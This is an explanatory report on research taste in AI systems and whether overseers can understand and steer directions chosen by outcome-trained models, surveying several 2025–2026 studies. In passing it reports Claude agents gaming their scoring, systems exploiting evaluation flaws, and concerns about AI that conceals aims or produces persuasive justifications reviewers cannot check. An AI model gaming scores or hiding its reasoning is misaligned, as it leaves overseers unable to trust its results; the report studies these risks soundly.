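# Can people understand and steer the research directions that outcome-trained AI chooses?

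## How AI systems learn to choose research directions

Laboratories have more ideas than they can test, so they have to decide which lines of work get people, computing time or money before they know how the work will turn out. A research direction is a line of work that receives such a commitment. It is broader than a single experiment and can occupy a group for years. Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which directions are worth pursuing. Human scientists acquire it slowly, by reading, running experiments and watching projects fail. Several groups have recently tried to train it into AI systems, mostly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots.

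In this report, "AI researcher" means any AI system that proposes, selects or carries out research. Its overseers are the people or bodies responsible for approving, redirecting or stopping its work. Their task is fairly easy when the system chooses what they would have chosen, but it gets harder when the system chooses something else and turns out to be right more often than they are.

Researchers used to divide their attention between choosing studies and carrying them out, and a single study could take months of skilled work. AI has begun to take over that work. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. According to the company, producing a result now takes almost no human time but still requires compute, and staff have far more ideas than it can pursue,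 so they still have to decide which experiments are worth running. Anthropic is describing its own product, and it concedes that its counts of code overstate the gain in productivity.

Taste matters even to a laboratory that can run many experiments, because each experiment uses computing time that another then cannot have, so a better chooser gets more out of the same machines. How much it matters is open to doubt. Anthropic points out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. A laboratory with mediocre taste might still do well at that kind of work if it ran a great many experiments.

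*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this effect. It compared 24 human experts, at least two per problem, with 20 language models on eight problems from AI development. The experts and models only described experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so coding skill did not count. Each model received a multiplier based on computing time. If the best human expert needs 20 hours on a graphics processor to reach a given score and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The problems were fixed in advance, and Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving.

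The models look weaker on that wider choice, at least by one standard. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from six language models with the ideas of human research communities, and the models fell well short. They found the directions a community works on more readily than the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. This standard treats agreement with the community as good taste, so a system that chose better than the community would score badly.

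### A hundred directions, compute for ten

Suppose a laboratory has 100 proposed research directions and enough compute for 10. Its senior researchers could read all the proposals and vote. The laboratory could also train an AI system to choose, but it would then have to decide what the system should learn from.

It might collect the verdicts its experts gave on earlier proposals and train the system to reproduce them. Such a system is imitation-trained. Or it might go through its archive, record how earlier directions turned out, and train the system to predict or bring about good results, whatever experts thought of the work beforehand. That system is outcome-trained, and the number computed from research results that the training tries to raise is its outcome reward. (A third option, process supervision, rewards steps or plans that people approve of.)

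The two systems could produce quite different lists of ten directions. An imitation-trained system tends to pick what experts recognize and can defend, and it inherits their blind spots. An outcome-trained system can learn regularities that no expert has noticed. Its overseers may then see no reason for four of the ten directions and have to decide whether to spend the compute on them anyway. The outcome reward is also only a measurable proxy for what the laboratory cares about, and by Goodhart's law a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target.

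### Learning from expert judgments

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a very direct case of imitation. Five language models each wrote an idea for each of 400 research requests that people had submitted to an online service, producing 2,000 ideas. Two human PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it. Three language models rated the same ideas for qualities such as novelty and feasibility, and Gu and colleagues treated each of these models as another researcher with its own tastes.

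Training then ran in two stages, separately for each rater, and neither stage used experimental results. In the first, a language model called a reward model learned to predict the rating that rater would give an idea. In the second, the researchers froze the reward model and used it to train a smaller model to write ideas. The smaller model wrote eight ideas for each request, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning, a method that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely, used the scores to adjust the smaller model.

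The reward models learned individual taste. On pairs of ideas for requests outside the training set, the model trained on the first person's ratings matched that person's ordering 76.6% of the time, and the second person's model matched theirs 80.0% of the time. Swapping the two models lowered accuracy by only two to five points, so the two people's tastes had much in common. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings predicted the humans' preferences much less well, with accuracies between 46% and 67%. The inputs differed somewhat between the two groups, but a laboratory that wants to capture its own people's taste would be unwise to rely on a general chatbot's ratings.

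The evidence for the trained idea writers is weaker. In blind comparisons with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, one human judge preferred the tailored writer's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other did in 17 of 30. A judge choosing at random would pick the tailored writer's idea in 19 or more of 30 pairs about one time in ten.

Another of their tests suggests that a system optimizing almost only for a rater's predicted taste can produce ideas that the rater does not much like. The full method also included a separate quality judge, which penalized flaws such as invented research gaps and repackaged literature. When Gu and colleagues removed this judge for one of the language-model raters, that rater preferred the full version in 69 of 76 comparisons. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so even a perfect match with a researcher's taste would not show whether that taste was good.

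Experts also disagree, so a laboratory has to decide whom to imitate. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between pairs of proposals and found sharply opposed preferences over the same pairs. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and depth, and models a person's preference between two proposals as a weighted sum of the score differences plus some conditional rules. Fifteen comparisons per researcher were enough to adapt the weights to that person.

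The starting point for the weights came from somewhere else. During training, a "teacher" model saw evidence that emerged only after the proposals, such as later results, follow-up work and citations, and used it to correct the rubrics and rules of a "student" that saw the proposals alone. The finished system therefore mixes hindsight with expert preference, and many practical systems probably will. It also keeps much of what it learned from hindsight in written rubrics and rules that a person can read. Most of the systems described below keep it in numerical weights, which nobody can read in that way. (TASTE, a benchmark built on experts' choices between AI-safety proposals, tests models against the same kind of signal.)

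### Learning from experimental results

Expert approval does not reliably show that a research idea works. Citing earlier expert reviews, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* that ideas from language models often look convincing but prove ineffective when human researchers carry them out. The obvious remedy is to train models on experimental results.

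In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict which of two competing methods would better achieve a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores). The model read the goal and descriptions of both methods with all results removed. The method that did better on more of the benchmarks in the published results was labeled the better one. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper's result tables, because scores from different papers may rest on different experimental conditions. The group collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair contained at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

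They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (continued its training) on these pairs and gave it a tool for searching older papers. A prediction counted only if the system picked the same winner when the two ideas swapped places. The fine-tuned system reached 77% on the full test set. GPT-4.1 scored about 51% without fine-tuning, and other leading models of the time did no better than chance even with the same search tool.

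The comparison with human experts used 45 harder pairs from natural language processing. Twenty-five specialists, five to a topic, spent about nine minutes on each judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Counting only the best human on each topic, chosen after the fact, raises the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%), two fewer than the system. The system also scored 63.6% on 33 further pairs built from unpublished ideas, for which the answers could not have leaked.

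Wen and colleagues trained the system in two ways: on labels that recorded only which option won, and on GPT-4.1's own written reasoning, filtered to keep only the chains that reached the right conclusion. Training on the labels gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for training on the reasoning. They suspect that the reasoning was bad, since a model guessing near chance will often reach the right answer through unsound steps. The more accurate version therefore gives overseers a verdict without reasons, and Wen and colleagues call it a black box.

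The researchers tried to find out what the system relied on. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea did not mislead it. They also had a language model propose shortcuts the system might be using, such as favoring mathematically complex methods, and kept 289 that they could test. Average accuracy fell from 81.3% to 68.5% when the suspected feature pointed to the wrong answer, so the system did depend on these features, but its accuracy was still well above chance. Even after these tests, the researchers could not rule out that the system used spurious features.

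In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on the same task. Their 11,488 pairs come from public leaderboards, which rank results on individual benchmarks, so each label reflects a single benchmark, whereas Wen's group took a vote over several. They also required the model to give the same answer in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 20 to 25% before training and 77.1% after training on labels alone, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

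The researchers also wanted reasons, so they used reinforcement learning to train a model to write an argument before answering. The reward depended on the format and on whether the answer was correct, not on the quality of the argument. One version wrote coherent arguments and scored 71.4%, about six points below the version that wrote none. In another, the written reasoning disappeared partway through training. When the researchers penalized short answers, the model repeated the same three or four sentences and then answered. A third version began making superficial claims, such as that one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions included no dates. The three versions trained to write arguments scored within a point and a half of each other, which gives little reason to think that the arguments were producing the answers.

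Part of what these systems learned is specific to one field. On pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and molecular property prediction, the small model trained on labels alone fell to 45.7%, level with GPT-5. The best reasoning version got 49.1%.

They also answer a narrower question than the laboratory's, because both groups compare methods that share a goal and a benchmark. The 100 proposed directions share neither. One may aim to make training cheaper and another to explain why models fail, and no leaderboard ranks the two against each other. The training pairs also come from published work, so a direction that a group dropped after six months of disappointing results is probably missing from them. A system of this kind could help the laboratory choose among ten ways to pursue a direction, but it would need a measure that applies to all 100 directions to help choose the direction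 itself.

### Citations, part result and part opinion

Citation counts are tempting to use because they exist for nearly every paper, whatever its goal. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used them to build a judge and then a proposer. They define a paper's impact as the total citations it can expect over all future years, and use its citations so far as a stand-in.

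The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, drawn from 2.1 million on a public preprint server. The papers in each pair come from the same field and about the same time, but one has significantly more citations. The judge is a language model that sees only titles, abstracts and publication dates. It writes out some reasoning, then predicts which paper has more citations.

Training rewards the final answer alone, with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each pair the judge produces a group of answers, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

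advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge writes eight answers and six are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. The algorithm then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Training also changes the reasoning text in whatever way helps produce right answers, and nothing checks whether the reasoning is true.

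Training raised the 30-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on 1,000 test pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% scored by the best large commercial model in the comparison. On papers from 2025, later than all the training data, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics and physics, though by less.

The second stage turns this judgment into proposals. The proposer reads the title and abstract of an existing paper and writes a group of follow-up ideas. The judge, in this stage a smaller one with 4 billion parameters, compares every idea with every other, and the reward for an idea is its win rate:

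reward = number of wins / (number of ideas − 1)

Eight ideas give 28 pairwise comparisons, and an idea that wins five of its seven scores 0.71. The same training algorithm then shifts the proposer towards ideas that win. Nobody has to define what makes an idea good in absolute terms, because the judge only compares the ideas with each other.

After training, the larger proposer beat its earlier version in 81.5% of cases, according to votes by three large language models. As a control, Tong and colleagues trained the same proposer against a judge that had never seen the citation data, and that version won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement by this measure therefore came without any learning from citations. Nobody carried out the proposed ideas, so only language models judged their promise.

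It is hard to tell from the citation-trained judge's accuracy what it has learned. Scientists cite work they build on, and they can keep building only on work that holds up, so citation counts partly reflect whether work holds up. But scientists also cite work because it is fashionable, comes from a well-known group or belongs to a crowded area. To reduce some of these influences, Tong and colleagues matched pairs by field and date. They also tested the judge on pairs linked to the same faculty member and on pairs with closely similar topics, and the gain from training was still 8 to 12 points. They acknowledge that such controls cannot remove every bias and that some important papers collect few citations at first.

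The judge also got better at predicting peer-review scores, which it had never trained on. On 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, it picked the higher-scoring paper 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. Tong and colleagues read this as a sign that scientific judgment transfers between measures. The improvement would also be expected if citations largely reflect community opinion, because review scores record opinion before the wider field has tried to use the work. The untrained model also did better on these pairs than on the citation pairs, so the review pairs may be easier.

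Citation training falls between imitation and outcome training. Citations come after the work, as outcomes do, but much of what they measure is other scientists' opinion. If the laboratory ranked its 100 directions this way, it would get a forecast of which ones the field will take up, which is a poor guide for a group trying to find what the field has overlooked.

### Choosing the next step within a project

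All of these systems compare ideas on paper. Anthropic tested choices made during real work, using general-purpose Claude models that, as far as it reports, it had not trained for this judgment. It went through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher had chosen a direction that led the session astray before it got back on track. Anthropic then gave various Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's or the researcher's suggestion was better.

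Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Since the models all faced the same moments, the increase is some evidence that they improved, but the percentages are much weaker evidence of how the models compare with people, because the test used only moments where the human's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic acknowledges this and reports in a footnote that on 127 moments where the human's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

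In practice, researchers face both kinds of moment without being told which is which. To decide whether to let the model choose the next step, they would need to know how often each kind occurs, which the two percentages do not show. The judge is also a Claude model, so it may favour the way another Claude model frames a problem. The low score on the second set shows only that any such bias does not outweigh everything else. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is also a much smaller decision than choosing a direction that takes up a tenth of a laboratory's compute.

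### Results used in training and results used in search

Research results can guide an AI system that does research in two ways, and an overseer can see different things in each. In training, the results change the system's weights, the numbers that affect all its later behaviour. In search at run time, the weights stay fixed. The system proposes ideas, which are tested and scored, and the scores are added to the text it reads before it proposes the next batch.

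Si and colleagues tried both with the same automated pipeline, which turns an idea written in plain language into code, runs it and returns a score. One problem was to improve the training of a small model for mathematical reasoning, and the other was to cut the time needed to train a small language model from scratch. They used leading commercial models for the search. In each round, some new ideas combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics problem rose from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best of the graduate students who had done the same exercise for a course. Training time on the other problem fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, compared with 2.1 minutes for the best human solution.

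They then used the same scores as an outcome reward to train an open model with 30 billion parameters. The average idea improved but the best idea did not, and in research the best idea matters most. The model had converged on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement, and its proposals became much less varied and its reasoning much shorter. Because the search used stronger models than the training, the experiment cannot show that search is better in general. It does show that an outcome reward can narrow what a system proposes while the average score rises, which a laboratory that saw only the average would miss.

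Some newer methods train a model during the search itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes a system that keeps training while it works on a single problem, using only that problem as its training environment. In *HarnessTTT* (2026), one model proposes changes to the search procedure, and another model with frozen weights carries it out. Using the reward to update the proposer's weights gave better results earlier than adding the reward to its input text. *HarnessTTT* also warns that a higher score may not mean a better solution, because the system may be exploiting a flaw in the evaluation.

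When an AI system searches for research ideas with fixed weights, overseers can read a log of which ideas it tried and how each one scored. If they come to distrust some of the results, they can delete them and run the search again. The log does not explain why the system proposed a given idea, but the results affect the search only through the log. If the system is instead trained on the results, they change its weights. Overseers then cannot remove the results' influence by deleting log entries, and that influence carries over to the system's next project.

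The laboratory with 100 directions might prefer search for that reason, but search needs scores that come back quickly. Si and colleagues gave each run on the second problem 25 minutes of training time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that when they hid the scoring method on four of their problems, one strong model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to establish the drop statistically. If a direction needs three years to show its worth, the laboratory won't have a score when it has to decide. It can run short pilot studies and assume that early results predict later ones, or it can use a system whose weights have already been trained on how older directions turned out.

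## What makes a research choice legible

A research choice is legible when overseers can understand it and assess the reasons for it with the time and knowledge they have. For example, a proposal that would take a specialist a month to work through is not legible to a committee that has one afternoon to review it.

An overseer who complains that "nobody understands" one of the system's ten directions could mean several things. The proposal itself may be unintelligible, or it may be perfectly clear and still give no hint of why it should work. These problems have different remedies, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any choice:

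1. Can the overseer understand what the system proposes?
2. Can the overseer see why it might work?
3. Can the overseer check afterwards whether it worked?
4. Can the overseer learn why the system preferred it?

Suppose the system proposes using a tenth of the laboratory's compute to train language models on documents with their paragraphs in reverse order. Any researcher could understand the proposal and write the code, but nobody in the laboratory can say why it should produce a better model.

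A plan to develop honesty tests for AI systems more capable than their testers has an obvious justification, since such tests could catch a system that conceals its aims. Judging whether the tests work is harder. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that developers cannot safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does, so they have to rely on proxies and judge how much the proxies reveal. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They also count steering a body of research, including choosing its directions, among such tasks.

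A choice can also be clear, well justified and easy to check even when no one knows why the system preferred it. Suppose a laboratory is deciding between two training methods, each with a sound published rationale. The predictor trained only on past benchmark winners picks one, and an experiment shows that it picked correctly. The overseers still don't know which features of the method led to the prediction. They could ask a system that writes explanations, but its stated reasons may differ from the factors that produced the choice, and checking whether they do takes separate tests.

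Even a good justification may not help an overseer choose. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) gives an example in which two language models read findings that match those of Si and colleagues, whose training on results improved the average idea but not the best one. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the finding that over 90% of ideas ran successfully, concluded that execution was no longer the problem, and chose to work on the learning objective. GPT-OSS 120B cited the finding that complex ideas ran less often and chose to improve the execution software, which was the direction the original researchers had proposed. Both arguments are easy to follow, and both choices seem reasonable, since Si and colleagues suggested better learning algorithms and more capable execution software as future work.

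### How an idea arises and whether it is any good

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how an idea arises from how it is justified. According to *Values in Science* (Aufrecht, 2010), Hans Reichenbach coined the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" in 1938. The context of discovery is how scientists arrive at a theory, and the context of justification is a rational reconstruction of their reasoning in a form that others can analyze logically, whether or not the scientists thought in that order. *On the inextricability of the context of discovery* (Arabatzis) quotes Reichenbach as saying that the act of discovery "escapes logical analysis". Karl Popper also thought that how someone gets an idea is a question for psychology, and that the logic of science deals only with testing it.

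A faithful explanation of why a system chose a research direction belongs to the context of discovery, while an argument that the direction is worth pursuing belongs to the context of justification. *Reichenbach Falls—And Rises?* (2017) discusses Paul Hoyningen-Huene's suggestion that the useful core of this distinction is the difference between describing and evaluating. Researchers who trace a choice to particular features of a network are describing the choice and have not yet evaluated whether the direction is worth the compute.

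The origin of a proposal is part of the evidence when overseers choose a research direction, although the distinction, taken strictly, suggests that they can ignore it. A chemist may get a hypothesis from a dream without making the experiments that test it any worse, but a laboratory has to commit its compute before those experiments exist. Some philosophers therefore divide inquiry into generation, pursuit and validation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, and choosing a research direction belongs to pursuit. If overseers learned that a system favored a direction because its results would be easy to inflate, they would have good reason to look at that direction again.

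### Why outcome training might erode legibility

The worry about outcome-trained systems can take the form of a short argument:

1. An outcome reward depends only on results, so a system gains nothing by choosing directions that people can understand.
2. Some good directions lack reasons that experts would accept beforehand.
3. Training on the outcome reward therefore favors some of these directions.
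4. Overseers cannot assess them.

In the training experiment that Si and colleagues ran, the model's argument for an idea could not raise the idea's reward, however brilliant or easy to follow it was. The researchers discarded the model's written reasoning and passed only the finished idea to the software that tested it. On the mathematics problem, the reward was the accuracy that the idea achieved. On the other problem, it was the reciprocal of the loss, a measure of prediction error. An idea whose code failed earned zero.

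That was a design decision, though, and developers can set other conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception in other language models. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper giving the method's motivation, at least five references, the training objective and the data. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to reproduce the work. The evaluator did not score unapproved methods, and the paper could not be edited afterwards, so an agent could not change its stated rationale after seeing its score.

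Rules like these give overseers a clear proposal and a justification written in advance. They can't guarantee that the stated motivation was the real reason for the choice, and an AI monitor's approval is weaker evidence of legibility than a human reader actually following the paper. Still, they show that a system can be required to consider its readers while it pursues a numerical score.

### Do good directions lack reasons that experts accept?

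Testing this requires knowing what experts thought of an idea before the work and how it fared afterwards. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports both for 43 ideas about new ways to prompt language models, 19 written by human researchers and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After experts had scored all the ideas as proposals, Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea within their preferred topics. These researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers about them. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the core method. Another group of 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a human or the AI had produced the ideas.

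| Mean score, 1–10 | Human ideas: proposal | Human ideas: finished project | AI ideas: proposal | AI ideas: finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea was counted once.

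Within each group, an idea's score as a proposal poorly predicted its score as a finished project. For the AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only 24 ideas. A correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54.

The written reviews suggest why experts had misjudged the proposals. Reviewers reading a proposal often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting that would be. They noticed missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and disappointing results when they reviewed finished projects. In six AI projects, the researchers had replaced a planned human evaluation with automatic scoring, which made at least one study less convincing. Excluding those six projects did not change the conclusions.

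Experts had therefore accepted reasons for ideas that did not work out. The erosion argument depends on the reverse case, a direction that works although experts see no good reason for it. Because the correlations were weak, some poorly rated proposals probably did comparatively well, but a low rating does not mean that experts saw no justification. The final scores were also expert opinions, though better informed ones, and every idea was small enough to carry out within three months. Bowkis and colleagues appeal to the history of science to show that expert judgment is unreliable, but the example they develop is also an idea that experts overrated, the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light.

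### Directions that nobody is likely to propose

The missing cases may be directions that experts never rate. *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to look for them. It calls a direction "alien" if it is coherent given the existing literature but existing researchers are unlikely to propose it.

They started with 16,068 papers on language models. A language model broke each paper into short statements about its methods, and clustering similar statements produced 273 "idea atoms", building blocks that recur across papers. One network then learned which atoms tend to appear together in a paper, which gives any combination a coherence score. Another learned to match combinations of atoms to authors on the basis of the authors' other work. If a combination lies close to what a group of authors has done before, it counts as available to the community.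 Artiles and colleagues ranked combinations by

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

with both quantities measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. The number β sets how hard the search pushes away from familiar territory, and they used 0.7. A combination one standard deviation above average in coherence and two above in unavailability scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.7. A more coherent but familiar one, at +2 and −1, scores only −0.1. They scored all 3.35 million possible sets of three atoms and kept the top 300, and a language model wrote each one up as a short research idea.

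In a small study with ten ideas per method, ten raters with postgraduate degrees compared the alien ideas with others. The alien ideas averaged 4.03 for overall quality, the same as ideas from combinations that Claude Opus 4.7 picked. The same language model wrote up every idea, and even those built from randomly chosen atoms averaged 3.75, which suggests that a fluent write-up can make almost any combination look reasonable. Fluent write-ups might sway the overseers of an AI researcher in the same way.

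Artiles and colleagues also tested whether the method could predict later research. Using only data from before 2025, they ranked 1.14 million combinations and checked the top 10,000 against papers from 2025. Ranking by coherence alone found 762 of the 2,424 combinations in those papers, about 36 times as many as expected by chance. Only 29 of the 762 were new, meaning that no earlier paper had contained all three atoms, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Setting β to 0.4 raised the number of new combinations to 40 but lowered the total to 453. At 0.9, the method found none at all.

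Fields seem to overlook some directions that later produce publishable work, mostly because nobody proposed them. There is little sign that these directions lacked a justification. The coherence score favors combinations that resemble published research, and every paper in the 2025 test had passed peer review. One of them, *Judge Decoding*, rose from rank 1,489 to first place when the ranking gave unavailability more weight. The machine-learning conference ICLR had selected it for an oral presentation, so its reviewers evidently accepted the reasons for it once somebody had written them down. Artiles and colleagues also warn that researchers may avoid a combination for ethical or safety reasons, and their score cannot distinguish this from a failure to think of it.

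### An AI researcher whose ideas people could follow

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) provides stronger evidence that expert expectations can miss good directions. It reports on a team of Claude agents working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using labels from a weaker model that makes mistakes. This is a small-scale version of a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The weak "teacher" had half a billion parameters and the strong "student" had 4 billion.

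The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% after training on correct labels, a method that gets the student to 75% using the teacher's labels recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running in parallel, each based on Claude Opus 4.6, recovered 0.97 within five days. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, loosely worded starting direction. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and code, and submitted predictions for scoring as often as they liked. They put in 800 hours between them, at a cost of about $18,000, and they were free to invent methods where the two humans had tuned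 known ones, so the comparison is far from even. (The agents also found ways to game the scoring, and one of their top ideas brought no clear gain on a production model.)

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. They describe most of the resulting ideas as simple and intuitive, and a few as alien. Their example of an alien idea, Overlap Density, is still easy enough to explain. Some of the teacher's labels are wrong, so the student is trained only on the more trustworthy half of the examples. The method selects that half using the strong model's internal grouping of examples. It favors examples that have many similar neighbors, whose labels fit their group, and about which the teacher is moderately confident, because very high confidence may come from a shortcut and very low confidence suggests noise. This method recovered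 0.75 of the gap.

An overseer can understand that proposal, see why it might work and look up its score. Wen and colleagues report that the agents' ideas all remained understandable, and that the researchers spent far less time understanding and checking them than inventing them would have taken. But these researchers were specialists reading about their own problem. A committee comparing 100 directions across several fields would have a harder time.

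The researchers do not expect the ideas to stay so readable. If developers optimize only for outcome rewards, they expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually, and science would then become a matter of raising a score without understanding. To prevent this, they propose adding "legibility training", which would presumably reward ideas that people can follow, but they do not say how it would work.

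Their own experiment could not test that prediction, because the agents used an outcome score to guide their search but were not trained on it. The proposals came from a general-purpose model with fixed weights that had learned largely from human writing, so unreadable proposals would have been surprising. A model whose weights had adapted to thousands of research results might behave differently.

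Wen and colleagues also doubt that AI researchers need taste. If taste means picking directions that turn out well, trying enough different ones might serve the same purpose. In their experiment, nine agents with different starting directions improved faster and finished higher than nine without them, which soon converged on a few approaches. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, runs that explored a wider range of methods did not tend to score higher, and giving five agents five different human-written ideas did not help either.

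Diversity can replace taste only when attempts take little time and compute. Each training run in the weak-to-strong experiment took less than two hours. The laboratory can't try all 100 of its directions, so it still has to choose. When it can make many attempts, its choices don't need to be as legible in advance, because it can wait for the scores.

### What training on results has favored so far

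The evidence so far from actual outcome training suggests that it doesn't lead models to strange ideas. Si and colleagues had their model propose 128 ideas in each round of training on one of their problems. At the start, 51 of the 128 were versions of two ideas that any specialist would recognize: replacing one standard normalization layer with another, and averaging saved copies of the model. These two ideas accounted for 119 of the 128 by round 68.

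The likely cause is that the model received a zero when its code failed. Code failed more often for ideas that came with long written reasoning, probably because those ideas were more complex. Training therefore favored short reasoning and simple ideas. Overseers could understand the proposals more easily but had less text in which to look for the model's reasons.

Agents that search with fixed weights have also stayed close to the literature. Chen and colleagues found that 98% of the methods their agents proposed against sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with users) used the same basic approach from earlier work. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64. It did at least as well on the benchmarks, but worse in a separate test of the model's behavior in conversation. The agents could therefore find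 less familiar methods with high scores, but did not settle on them until novelty was required. Learning from later results can even bring a system closer to expert opinion, as when the citation-trained judge became better at predicting peer-review scores.

The existence of unexplained good directions also does not show that training favors them. An outcome reward gives no credit for either legibility or obscurity. Suppose that 20 of the laboratory's 100 directions would succeed, and that experts can see no justification for five of those 20. A system that picked ten of the 20 at random would include two or three of the five on average, while one that imitated the experts would include none. Outcome training would therefore give overseers some choices they cannot explain simply by removing the filter of expert judgment.

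The proportion would rise further if the unexplained directions also led to better results. That could happen in a mature field, where human researchers have already tried most of the good ideas they know how to justify. None of these experiments measured whether this happens.

Methods can also become hard to follow by accumulating parts. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate the complexity of every method, and the ratings rose over time for all ten problems they studied. In the weak-to-strong experiment, complexity rose early and then levelled off while scores kept improving. Among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and better scores weakened or reversed. Some of the added complexity may contribute nothing, so overseers could reasonably ask for a simpler version before trying to understand the original.

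### Assessing a direction without a justification

Overseers may be able to assess a direction without seeing why it should work. For example, the laboratory could train a small model on documents with reversed paragraphs and find out within days whether the model improved. It would not need a theory if the small test predicted full-scale results and measured what the laboratory cares about. The claim that overseers cannot assess unexplained choices therefore holds only for directions with neither a convincing justification beforehand nor a reliable check afterwards.

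Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, contains many tasks of this kind. Scientists in most fields can correct a mistaken judgment when later experiments contradict it, but a mistaken judgment that an AI system is safe could lead developers to deploy it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI researchers to make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Later, the research may depend on arguments that people cannot follow.

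Rewarding human approval instead of results would not solve this. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a system to satisfy reviewers, the errors that remain are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The system may get better at writing justifications for bad directions as well as good ones. In the execution study, experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ones until someone had spent 100 hours executing each idea. A laboratory that asked only whether reviewers accepted the justification would therefore have funded the AI ideas first.

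## How well human scientists can explain their own taste

Laboratories already fund research directions that nobody can fully justify, because they rely on the taste of senior researchers. If those researchers cannot explain their choices, it may be unfair to demand that an AI system explain its choices.

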